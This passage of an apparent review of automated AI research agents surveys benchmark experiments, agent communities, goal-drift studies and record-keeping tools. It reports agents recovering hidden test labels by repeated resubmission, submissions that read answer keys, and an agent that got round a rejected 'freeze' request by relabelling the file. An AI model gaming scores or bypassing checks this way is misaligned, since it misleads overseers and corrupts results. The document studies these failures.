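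Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods on the same data, and their best PGR was 0.23. The gap between their result and the agents' is very large, even though the comparison favours the agents in some ways. At eight hours a day, two people would have put in 112 hours, and they were adjusting existing methods, not inventing new ones. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge essentially turned the test set into a validation set (data for choosing between methods).

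The agents' methods became more complex early on, but their complexity then levelled off while the PGR kept rising. A long search could instead have produced ever more complicated methods that fitted one dataset.

Their ideas transferred less reliably. The best method also worked on mathematical and programming data after the team adjusted its settings. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on programming, because it relied heavily on the student's untrained guesses, which were much weaker on programming. The team tried one high-scoring method (PGR 0.78) on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but the gain was only half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect their way of eliciting the larger model's judgments was too crude, but they also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the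 agents started with.

Some of the agents' tricks raised the score without solving the problem. On the mathematical data, an agent noticed that the most frequent answer to a question was often correct, so it could do well without the teacher. On the programming data, agents ran the candidate programs to see which ones worked. They also recovered hidden test labels by changing one prediction, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose. A cap on submissions stopped such tricks only when it was very strict, around ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

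An agent that does this still tracks its numerical target but ignores the reason for it, so a better memory for the score would not help.

### Convergence on the same few methods

Wen and colleagues ran two teams of nine agents. Each agent in one team started with a different broad research direction, while those in the other team chose their own. Claude sorted every idea into one of 11 families, such as data filtering or self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The researchers measured the variety of the agents' current ideas using entropy, which the jailbreak project AS-1 had applied to a model's answers. Entropy is 3.17 bits when the nine agents work on nine different families, 1.44 bits when five work on self-training, two on data filtering and two on a third family, and zero when all nine work on the same family.

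Without assigned directions, the agents quickly converged on a few families of methods, including self-training. The team with assigned directions kept its methods varied, improved faster and finished with a higher PGR. There was only one team of each kind, so chance could account for some of the difference.

When a group converges like this, each additional agent contributes less as the run goes on, even if every agent works as well as before. But the agents evidently favored some directions from the start. In preliminary tests, the team had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments, and these also clustered around directions such as self-training. More sampling, checking and debate reduced the clustering but didn't eliminate it.

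Researchers had seen such repetition two years earlier in a test that involved no long run. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics. After they removed near-duplicates, only about 200 ideas (5%) remained per topic.

A simple model explains why this can look like degradation. Suppose a language model picks at random from N equally likely ideas. After n picks, the expected number of different ideas is

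N × [1 − (1 − 1/N)^n]

With N = 200, the first 100 picks give about 79 different ideas and the next 100 add about 48. The last 100 of 1,000 picks add fewer than one on average. The model has not changed, but it has already produced almost all of its ideas. Real models favour some ideas over others, so repetition would begin sooner.

Remembering earlier ideas could help here, unlike with label recovery, because the model could avoid proposing them again. But memory would only help it go through the ideas it already has more efficiently. The nine agents converged even though they could read one another's findings.

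### Two-day searches on ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used automated researchers to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed training methods, tried them on small models for about 30 minutes at a time, and posted the results to a shared forum and leaderboard.

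Each agent began every iteration in a fresh session. A memory file listed what it had tried and how each attempt had scored, so its context window did not have to hold two days of work. The search was therefore a series of short jobs connected by a written record, much like a Kosmos run.

The score was harder to exploit than the one Wen and colleagues had used. The agents submitted a trained model instead of predictions and never saw the test examples. For each of three to five benchmarks, a separate program calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed. It then took the geometric mean, which penalizes neglecting one benchmark more than the arithmetic mean does. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an arithmetic mean of 0.33 but a geometric mean of zero. The program also disqualified methods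 that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

Before training, agents had to write a short paper describing the method. The scaffold then froze this paper, so an agent could not rewrite its reasoning to fit the result. One monitor checked the code for forbidden data, and another checked that the code matched the paper.

On all ten problems, the leading method outperformed the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. This is better evidence of transfer than Wen and colleagues had, though an untrained model is a weak baseline. Optimising for more than one benchmark appears to have mattered, since the results did not generalise when the agents optimised for only one.

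For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research each had up to eight hours to develop a method, and they contributed 30 ideas on seven of the problems. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers never saw how their ideas scored and could not revise them. The agents' best result was also the highest of roughly 150, so some of their advantage comes from picking the maximum of many noisy scores. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues accept that this is not a direct comparison.

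The agents converged less here than in the earlier experiment. Their ideas became only slightly less varied while their scores rose, and starting five agents from different human ideas did not improve the results. In a separate test, 30 runs that each started from a human idea did about as well as 30 that did not.

Several things could explain the difference from the weak-to-strong result. The agents in the later study used a newer model, began with a shared survey of the literature and searched the web again before each proposal. The researchers also sorted ideas into different families for each problem, so the two measures of variety aren't directly comparable. Assigned directions may help only when agents would otherwise choose badly.

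The team could also increase novelty by rejecting proposals that a language model judged too familiar. For sycophancy, this raised the winning method's novelty score from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for the human ideas. So the agents could produce less familiar ideas when required to, at least by that judge's standard.

### Thousands of ideas and 21 advances

A score also makes it practical to run a search in which nearly every idea fails. *DeepScientist* (2025), by Weng, Zhu and colleagues, describes a system that spent about a month searching for better methods on three AI problems. It generated about 5,000 ideas and tested about 1,100. Of these, 21 advanced the work, which is 1.9% of the ideas tested and 0.4% of those generated. The search used more than 20,000 GPU hours, or roughly 950 for each advance.

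These totals don't show whether the system got better or worse over the month. If each test had the same 1.9% chance of success, advances would come about once every 52 tests, and long gaps between them would be normal. As with the AI Scientist's tree search, only comparing the success rates of earlier and later attempts could show whether performance changed.

A small comparison suggests that a group can keep making progress where another system stops. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) introduced teams of agents that organise themselves. According to Scripps AI Enablement, the system started from a solution with a score of 0.9777, where lower is better, and accepted seven improvements in 93 experiments, reaching 0.9730. A rival system, Autoresearch, accepted none in 100. If the experiments were independent, a difference this large in favour of the teams would occur by chance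 about 0.5% of the time, but they were not, because each improvement changes the starting point for the next experiment.

The same system found a method for predicting how mutations affect a protein. On the protein it was developed for, the method raised the correlation between predicted and measured effects from 0.747 to 0.840. Applied unchanged to a standard collection of 217 datasets, it raised the average correlation from 0.657 to 0.700, a gain about half as large.

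The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch another sphere of the same size without overlapping. Its exact value in 11 dimensions is unknown. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents on an open platform raised the best known lower bound from 593 to 604 by posting solutions, discussing them and borrowing from each other. The program that checked the solutions also had to be refined during the work, so the automatic score was not fully ready at the start.

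Borrowing helped in this case because a program could verify each improvement. It can be harmful when the apparent leader is wrong or only looks better by luck.

### Twelve weeks without a common score

*A Society of AI Scientists* (Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, November 2026) describes a much broader experiment, in which alphaXiv, a platform for sharing and discussing preprints, hosted 936 agents from 35 laboratories for twelve weeks. People supplied the hardware, budgets and research topics but were not supposed to write code, debug it or edit papers (Maier, 2026, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*). About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Most experiments trained or examined open-weight language models with up to 14 billion parameters.

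Individual experiments could still measure quantities such as accuracy, but no program could calculate which of two studies contributed more to science. The agents wrote 936 studies and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms. They criticised each other's plans, repeated calculations and posted failed experiments. One laboratory started a journal with agents as editors and referees.

The twelve-week run was a collective effort made up of many shorter projects. The agents produced one study each on average, and the experiment grew from one laboratory to five and then 35, so many agents must have joined late. Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) adds that the study has not been peer reviewed, and that the laboratories themselves reported how much people had intervened.

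### Correct numbers and wrong conclusions

The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from. Agents audited headline findings by recalculating them from the saved files, and they reproduced every claim they tested. None of the tested claims had the untraceable numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found in other agents' papers.

Recalculating a number does not show that the experiment behind it was sound. When a credit outage made the agent journal's referees unavailable, its editor read the code of three submissions. One program looked up the answer key, another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and the third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, an agent audited its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, the reported accuracy dropped from 91.7%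 to 64.6% and was no longer statistically significant.

A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs that could test them on the authors' data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the headline conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. Several criticisms may have concerned the same paper, so these figures don't show what share of papers had their conclusions overturned. The results are compatible with the perfect audit record, because an agent can calculate a figure correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

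Referees that read only the text were much less useful. They spotted the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, apparently because the corrected papers acknowledged the limitation. The referees evidently needed to run the code to tell a mistake from an acknowledged limitation.

The interpretation of negative results was especially poor. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result (no statistically significant effect), 68% treated it as proof of no effect. The TabPFN agent made a similar mistake in its six-day run when it concluded from six failed signals that none could work.

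Suppose a new method really does raise accuracy from 80% to 82%, and an agent tests the old and new methods on separate sets of 500 examples. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20/500 + 0.82 × 0.18/500) ≈ 2.5 percentage points

The real improvement is smaller than the noise, so a test at the usual 5% level would miss it about 87% of the time. An agent that then reports "no effect" has the numbers it needs to see that the experiment was too small to answer the question, but lacks the judgment to do so. It could make this error even in a run lasting one afternoon.

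Maier also describes agents that failed to check what their results meant and mistook technical faults for discoveries. One plotted thousands of errors caused by a model's rate limit and presented them as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

Some of the community's habits were better than those of many human fields. Maier reports that 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory publicly corrected their own unpublished claims, making 32 corrections in total. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, so the agents were willing to publish failures.

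### How much was new?

Two Gemini models compared 202 of the agents' studies with matched human preprints without knowing who had written them. The average scores appear in a Russian news report, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026):

| Criterion (out of 10) | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Claims match the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
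| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. The scores may also be unreliable. The team checked 21 set-ups in which a model judges text alone, and all of them failed a simple test involving papers with scrambled words.

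A comparison within one field found a much larger gap. The agents' most popular topic was continual learning, which concerns how a model can learn new things without losing what it learned before. Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 of the agents' studies with 166 papers that leading conferences had accepted in 2025 and 2026:

| Share of papers that | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
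| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline | 11% | 76% |

Most of the agents' studies stopped after diagnosing a problem in a test environment the agents had built. When agents and people studied the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use.

The comparison is not quite fair, because conferences select for new and successful methods, while the agents' studies had no such filter. But selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap in novelty. If conferences accept 32% of submissions, as ICLR did in 2025, and 90% of accepted papers introduce something new, at least 29% of all submissions do, even if every rejected paper contains nothing new. The true share is probably far higher. Selection could explain more of the difference in successful fixes, since conferences rarely favour papers whose method failed.

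The community also did little to build on its own work. Chains of citations, in which one study cites another that cites a third, were no deeper than a random baseline would predict. According to Báo Mới, agents preferred to cite work from their own group and to make small changes to familiar topics. If later studies seldom depend on earlier ones, twelve weeks of research may accomplish little more than many separate short projects could.

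### When agents can see who is ahead

In the same study's controlled trials, showing agents each other's scores led them to cluster around an early leader instead of exploring. Visible scores can therefore increase repetition, even though they also help agents recognise good ideas.

This can happen even if each agent behaves sensibly. Suppose method A has a true accuracy of 62% and method B 60%, and random variation shifts each test result by about three points. After one test of each method, B has a 32% chance of looking better. If every agent then switches to B and improves it, nobody collects the evidence that A was better. If the agents instead run ten tests of each method and compare the averages, the chance of picking the wrong one falls to about 7%.

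In *The Agentic Scientist*, Ha (2026) sees the same two weaknesses in autonomous research agents generally: a narrow range of ideas and "myopic hill-climbing", in which an agent takes whatever small step improves the score now. His system leaves room for human researchers to supply ideas.

Other designs try to delay convergence. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), a community called Station starts with six agents from three companies, each with its own research role. For its first 20 time steps, a new agent cannot see the others' messages or shared knowledge, but it can read the notes of its predecessors in the same line of research. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) proposes that agents compete for computing time through grant applications, which independent reviewers compare before any work begins. Reviewers with similar preferences could still fund similar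 projects. In the alphaXiv community, agents on the same model families shared blind spots.

Hiding scores altogether would also have a drawback, because an agent that cannot see what worked for another may spend days rediscovering it. In the weak-to-strong experiment, assigning the agents different starting directions was a compromise, since they could still share findings and code.

### What a score might explain

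The scored groups made more measurable progress, but they also had easier problems. People had already chosen the question and defined success, which required much of the judgment that the six-day agents lacked. Experiments were short, at less than two hours per training run in the weak-to-strong project and about 30 minutes in the work on alignment failures. The scaffolds also differed, since the alignment agents started each attempt afresh from a record of past scores, while each laboratory in the alphaXiv community set up its own agents.

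The studies also reported different parts of their output. Chen and colleagues tested the best of about 150 methods. DeepScientist succeeded with 21 of about 5,000 ideas, so it would have looked like a failure if judged by its average idea. The continual learning figures, by contrast, include ordinary studies along with any excellent ones.

A score may therefore help more with selection than with the research itself. With a score, a program can easily find one good method among thousands of bad ones, while people had to sort through the alphaXiv community's papers to decide which results deserved attention. A low score also gives an agent a clear reason to abandon an approach, something the agents in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* rarely did. But an agent that relies only on the score can discard a good idea that failed because of a bad setting. Wen and colleagues argue that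 an agent should read the training logs and repair such an experiment before giving up on the idea.

The score probably also reduces the agents' need to stay coherent, because the scoring program scores the last attempt against the same goal as the first, whatever the agents have forgotten. But it doesn't check anything outside that goal, such as whether the agents followed an unwritten rule against recovering the test labels.

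Researchers could isolate the effect of scoring by giving two groups of agents the same problem, model and scaffold and letting only one group see a score. The alphaXiv trials come closest to this, but they changed whether agents could see each other's scores, not whether the problem had a score.

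## Experiments that vary length, memory or record-keeping

In most long research projects, difficulty, files and human help change with length. A few experiments separate their effects, mostly by giving models tasks much simpler than research.

### Adding numbers for a hundred turns

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that supplies both the plan and the facts, so the model can fail only in carrying out the steps. The prompt includes a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

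One experiment tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them write out any reasoning before answering. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result, and the model's error rate on the first turn was much lower.

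The first turn is an easy baseline because the total starts at zero and the model only has to look up a number. The sums also get slightly harder, since the total usually has three digits by turn 100. But accuracy kept falling over later turns too. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Carrying a wrong total forward therefore didn't count as a new error, as it did in Mittal's tests.

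### Errors that lead to more errors

The decline may occur because models use their context less well as it gets longer, or because wrong answers already in the context make further wrong answers more likely. Sinha and colleagues call the second effect self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text in a likely way, and a series of wrong answers is likely to continue with another.

To separate the effect of earlier errors from that of a longer context, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The history was equally long in every condition, so any difference between conditions had to come from the errors. If accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even with an error-free history, the cause was the longer context or the harder sums.

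Both effects appeared, but larger models overcame only the effect of length. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, had almost perfect accuracy at turn 100 when their history contained no errors. Their accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers in that history increased.

This is better evidence than the bursts of errors in real agents' logs, because hard tasks could also cause those bursts. In this case the experimenters inserted the errors themselves, so task difficulty cannot explain the result.

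How much harm self-conditioning does over a long run depends on its strength. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has an error rate of a with a clean history, and that every percentage point of errors in its history adds b percentage points to that rate. The error rate then moves towards

a / (1 − b)

With a = 2% and b = 0.5, the error rate rises early in the run and then settles near 4%. With b = 0.9, the limit is 20%, and the rate approaches it so slowly that it would still be rising after thousands of turns.

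### Reasoning and shorter histories

Reinforcement learning trains reasoning models to work through a problem in writing before they answer. With this reasoning turned on, the Qwen3 models were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors.

Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning may teach a model to complete the task instead of continuing the text. Alternatively, these models may treat each turn more independently because their earlier reasoning is missing from the history. The experiment does not show which is right.

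Gemma3-12B also kept going for longer when it could see only the most recent turns. This works because the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past. But a research agent that saw only its last few steps would lose its hypothesis, its settings and its negative results.

Asking the models to recheck their previous totals was less effective. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

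In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy:

| Model (2025) | Additions in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

A research agent would write a short program to do these sums. Sinha and colleagues reply that much reasoning is too fuzzy to turn into a program. They also examined failed runs on three more realistic agent benchmarks and estimate that 20% to 48% resembled self-conditioning. They found these cases by searching for descriptions of agents repeating their mistakes, a method that can establish that the pattern is common among failures but not what caused it.

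### Can an agent return to its original goal?

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents confuse one goal with another, which can't happen when a model only adds numbers. They put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund and used the system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the context, to tell each agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. At each step, representing three months, the agent received news and prices and could buy or sell shares. The two goals required different shares, so the agent's trades showed which goal it was following.

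The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. In one test, emails and news articles argued for the opposite goal over 30 steps. All four models drifted when the system prompt just stated the goal. A more forceful prompt that called it the agent's only goal almost eliminated the drift.

In a harder test, the system prompt told the agent to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then go back to reducing emissions. All four models drifted more after a longer profit phase, though to very different degrees. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in any of 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. Its only lapse was a slight failure, in the hardest conditions, to sell shares left over from the profit phase.

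Arike and colleagues then tested whether the agent drifted because the instruction was too far back in its context. They replaced the whole profit phase with a single repeated token, which kept the distance the same but removed the agent's past behaviour. The agent drifted much less in nearly every case, so distance explains little of the drift.

Next, Arike and colleagues kept the incoming messages but replaced all the agent's replies with a meaningless sentence. The more of these replacements the context contained, the less able the agents were to resume the task. They conclude that agents tend to copy the pattern of their own past actions, but call this evidence only suggestive because most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. They also score an agent that repeats nonsense as having drifted completely, although it hasn't adopted another goal.

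The copying resembles self-conditioning, except that the earlier behaviour was correct at the time. The agent was supposed to pursue profit in the first phase, and its record of success made it harder for the agent to stop.

### The same simulation with newer models

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simulation with GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They scored drift at each step as

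0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned − misaligned) / total

where the three terms are the money in shares that fit the goal, the money in shares that don't, and the total budget. If the agent has invested everything, this is just the misaligned share, so an agent with 20% of its money in the wrong shares scores 0.2. Unlike Arike and colleagues' cumulative score for purchases, it returns to zero if the agent corrects its portfolio.

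Menon and colleagues pressured the models for 30 steps to abandon the profit goal. The newer models showed essentially no drift, but GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still drifted.

The newer models did worse when they inherited another agent's mistakes. Menon and colleagues took a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from its goal and had each newer model continue it for ten steps, with the original goal still in the system prompt. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but did not fully act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the original goal consistently.

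In the version with a temporary goal, a longer history made recovery harder. When the inherited run had spent 16 steps on the temporary goal, GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini reliably eliminated the drift within ten steps. After 32 steps on that goal, only GPT-5.1 did. The other models typically spent new money correctly but kept the old shares.

Some of this apparent drift came from ambiguous instructions rather than from the agent losing track of its goal. GPT-5-mini followed the goal imperfectly when "budget" could be read as only new money, but consistently once the system prompt stated that the budget included shares it already held.

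Menon and colleagues also tested whether models would abandon a goal they had pursued themselves. After 15 steps, they replaced the profit goal in the system prompt with the emissions goal, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning. The new goal was in the context, so better memory would not have helped the models that ignored it.

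The effect also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, agents had to prioritize insured patients, despite staff messages and patient deaths that gave them reason to prioritize by medical need. After taking over from a drifting agent, every model except Qwen3-235B largely recovered. Menon and colleagues think this task may be easier because the agent only has to sort a queue.

An AI scientist system could pass on drift in the same way when it hands a project to a new agent. However, Menon and colleagues handed over whole transcripts, including every reply from the drifting agent, while many research scaffolds pass on only a summary or a list of results. These shorter handoffs might transmit less drift, or they might omit the evidence that anything had gone wrong.

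### Experiment cards in a robotics project

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, examined a system that ran experiments in simulation on how a four-legged robot can cross a room full of obstacles. The robot learned at one density of obstacles and was then tested at six, some of them much higher. The system's score gave extra weight to the most crowded rooms.

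Zhang and colleagues use "drift" to describe how their earlier system tended to make small refinements to its best design instead of testing the ideas behind it. This kind of drift concerns the choice of experiments, so an agent could drift even if it remembered everything.

The main remedy was the experiment card, a file with fixed fields. Before training begins, an agent must record the reason for the experiment, a prediction and the result that would falsify it. Agents may not change these entries once the experiment runs. Later entries cover the outcome, an analysis of its cause and the next open question. In one case, a method raised the score by 2.6 points, but the system recorded the prediction as false because the card had set a threshold of three points.

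The system also included kkanbu, a component that stored one researcher's preferences as a graph. Other agents consulted it about what to read, what to test, how to analyse the results and what to do next. To measure its effect, Zhang and colleagues ran eleven streams of research with kkanbu and eleven without it:

| | With kkanbu | Without kkanbu |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 45 | 34 |
| Hypotheses falsified, out of completed experiments | 20 of 27 | 19 of 27 |
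| Best score for a trained robot policy | 88.5 | 91.0 |
| Experiments that adapted the robot's behaviour after training | 5 | 0 |

An audit found no violations of the experimental rules in either arm, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the system's structure alone is enough to prevent drift. However, both arms used the cards. The only comparison without them is the team's earlier system, which also lacked the new division of labour between agents, so the effect of the cards is unproven. Testing it would require a third arm with the same agents, rules and score but ordinary notes in place of cards.

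The similar falsification rates are also weak evidence that the arms were equally honest. With 27 experiments in each arm, the true rate could differ by more than 20 percentage points in either direction. A high rate can also mean a system makes poor predictions and reports them faithfully. A different researcher operated each arm, so some differences between the arms may come from the operators.

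In one stream without kkanbu, earlier failures did shape later work. The first two experiments failed, and the analyses traced the problem to the expert program the robot was copying, which had never stepped sideways in about 8.65 million recorded moments. The third experiment added sidestepping and braking to the expert. The same robot policy, trained on new recordings of the expert, then produced the best trained result in either arm.

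That chain was only three experiments long. The streams averaged about four experiments each with kkanbu and three without it, so the study provides little evidence about whether cards would keep a chain of 50 experiments on course.

### One diagnosis, seven times

The cards recorded each failure, but without kkanbu the streams could not see one another's failures. Seven streams separately diagnosed the same weakness in the expert before one acted on it. Three streams also ran four experiments on the same unsuccessful idea, a change to how the robot's training rewarded braking. With kkanbu, a failure measured in one stream influenced the design of another within a day.

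A shared list of failed experiments might have had the same effect without any record of a researcher's preferences. Neither arm had such a list, so the study can't separate the effect of preferences from the effect of passing on results.

*Sibyl-AutoResearch* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of connection an "update path", meaning the route by which a trial's result changes what the system does later. Suppose a pilot experiment exposes a broken metric. A note about the problem is not enough if neither the planner nor the writer reads it. The planner should stop relying on the metric, and the writer should weaken any claims based on it.

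Wang and colleagues built Sibyl, a system that keeps its plans, results, reviews and lessons in files and sends each lesson to the agent that needs it. Sibyl is also supposed to change its scaffold when the same process failure recurs. For example, if results files keep going missing, it should add a check that blocks the next stage until they exist.

An update counts as successful only if the files contain the original result, a later change in behaviour, and a documented link between the two. Wang and colleagues found eight clear cases when they searched past runs. The change usually came one iteration after the result, and never more than three.

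Eight cases show that Sibyl can learn from a failure within a project, but not how often it does. The success rate would be 80% if the runs contained ten lessons worth acting on, but only 2% if they contained 400. Wang and colleagues also say these records do not show that Sibyl performs better than other systems.

Researchers could measure the benefit of update paths by borrowing Sinha and colleagues' method. They could plant the same fault, such as a broken metric, in many runs. In half of the runs, the resulting lesson would go to the planner, and in the rest it would stay in a general log. If update paths work, the planner should drop the bad metric more often in the first group. Researchers could also vary the number of steps between the lesson and the next relevant plan to see whether the benefit changes with the length of that gap.

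### Seventeen hours on a psychology study

Memory and review are easier to test in a system that can repeat a whole project within a day. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one that produced three psychology papers, using models such as Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini. Each study took an average of about 17 hours of computing, excluding data collection, with about half of that time spent on data analysis. Explore Science, the company that built the system, employs several of the authors.

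The studies concerned visual memory, the ability to rotate objects in the mind, and the vividness of mental images. The system chose the hypotheses, calculated the sample size, set up recruitment, analysed the data and wrote the papers. People supplied the psychological tests, launched and monitored the experiment, and selected some of the final figures. All three papers used the same 288 recruits, 277 of whom provided usable data. The system had calculated that the third study needed 566 participants.

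Wehr and colleagues say the system sustained coherent coding and statistical reasoning for more than eight hours. They compare this with METR's time horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but that figure measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model runs. A slow or repetitive program could run all day on a task that a person would finish in an hour.

The runs finished, and expert reviewers praised the papers' statistical methods and clear writing. But the reviewers found that one paper gave different numbers of participants in different sections. Another contained confusing statements about a threshold that the system had set at 70% in its plan but applied at 65%. An agent that lost track of its earlier decisions might make mistakes like these, so the studies are not good evidence of a long run without drift. Wehr and colleagues also do not compare the quality of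 early and late steps.

They did test the effect of removing the system's "dynamic memory", which finds papers and builds a searchable collection for each project:

| | With dynamic memory | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average year of the newest paper cited | 2025 | 2019 |
| Average number of invented references | 0 | 6 |

This is a large improvement, but mainly in access to the literature. A model without access to recent papers has to rely on its training data, even in a ten-minute run. The test does not show whether the memory helped the system keep to its own earlier decisions.

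Removing the reviewers had broader effects. Wehr and colleagues removed the review agents from four stages, one stage at a time, and ran the same study three times in each condition. Without a reviewer for the methods, the analysis or the writing, one of the three runs failed completely. Without a reviewer for the figures, two of the three runs had missing parts. Papers written without a writing reviewer were also more repetitive and less coherent.

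Three runs per condition are too few to measure these effects precisely. Wehr and colleagues separately repeated one study five times with the full system and reached the same broad conclusion each time. Even if all five runs are a fair comparison, three failures in nine runs against none in five would occur by chance about 23% of the time. The differences in the papers are stronger evidence than the failure counts, since a reviewer can catch a bad regression or a contradiction that the writing agent overlooked.

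### What better records removed and what they left

Records work best against faults that a program can detect by comparing files. Wang and colleagues list five classes of fault that Sibyl caught, including duplicate results, outdated numbers and unsupported statistics. Sibyl blocked them, weakened the claims that relied on them, or scheduled a repair. A system could catch such faults even if no agent remembered where the numbers came from.

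However, the agent must not be able to bypass the check. IdeaHorizon's *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a platform for projects that last tens of hours. In one project, an agent had to freeze a manuscript so that nobody could change it later. The tool rejected the request, so the agent saved the file again, labelled as frozen, and recorded what it had done. The agent still remembered the requirement, so a reminder would not have helped.

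IdeaHorizon now enforces such rules in software where it can. For example, an experiment can't start until the system has a frozen plan for it. The company is describing its own product and reports no comparison with other systems, so the evidence consists of individual cases. One case shows how easily a memory system can exist without having any effect. In an earlier configuration, only one type of agent received any memory when the system started agents in the ordinary way.

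Better records did not produce better ideas. In the robotics project, kkanbu spread lessons between streams and vetoed methods that broke the rules, but some of its own suggestions led to the failures that used the most resources. Its numerical predictions were often wrong even when its designs succeeded, and its hypotheses were no more likely to be right than those of the system without kkanbu. The psychology system kept detailed records of its analyses but still drew conclusions its data did not support.

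A required field can also lead an agent to make something up. One of IdeaHorizon's checks required a numerical threshold for rejecting a hypothesis, and an agent had to apply it to a historical question with nothing to measure. The agent decided that a gap of 30 years would weaken the hypothesis and a gap of 20 would refute it. A system could preserve that rule perfectly for the rest of the project even though the numbers had no basis.
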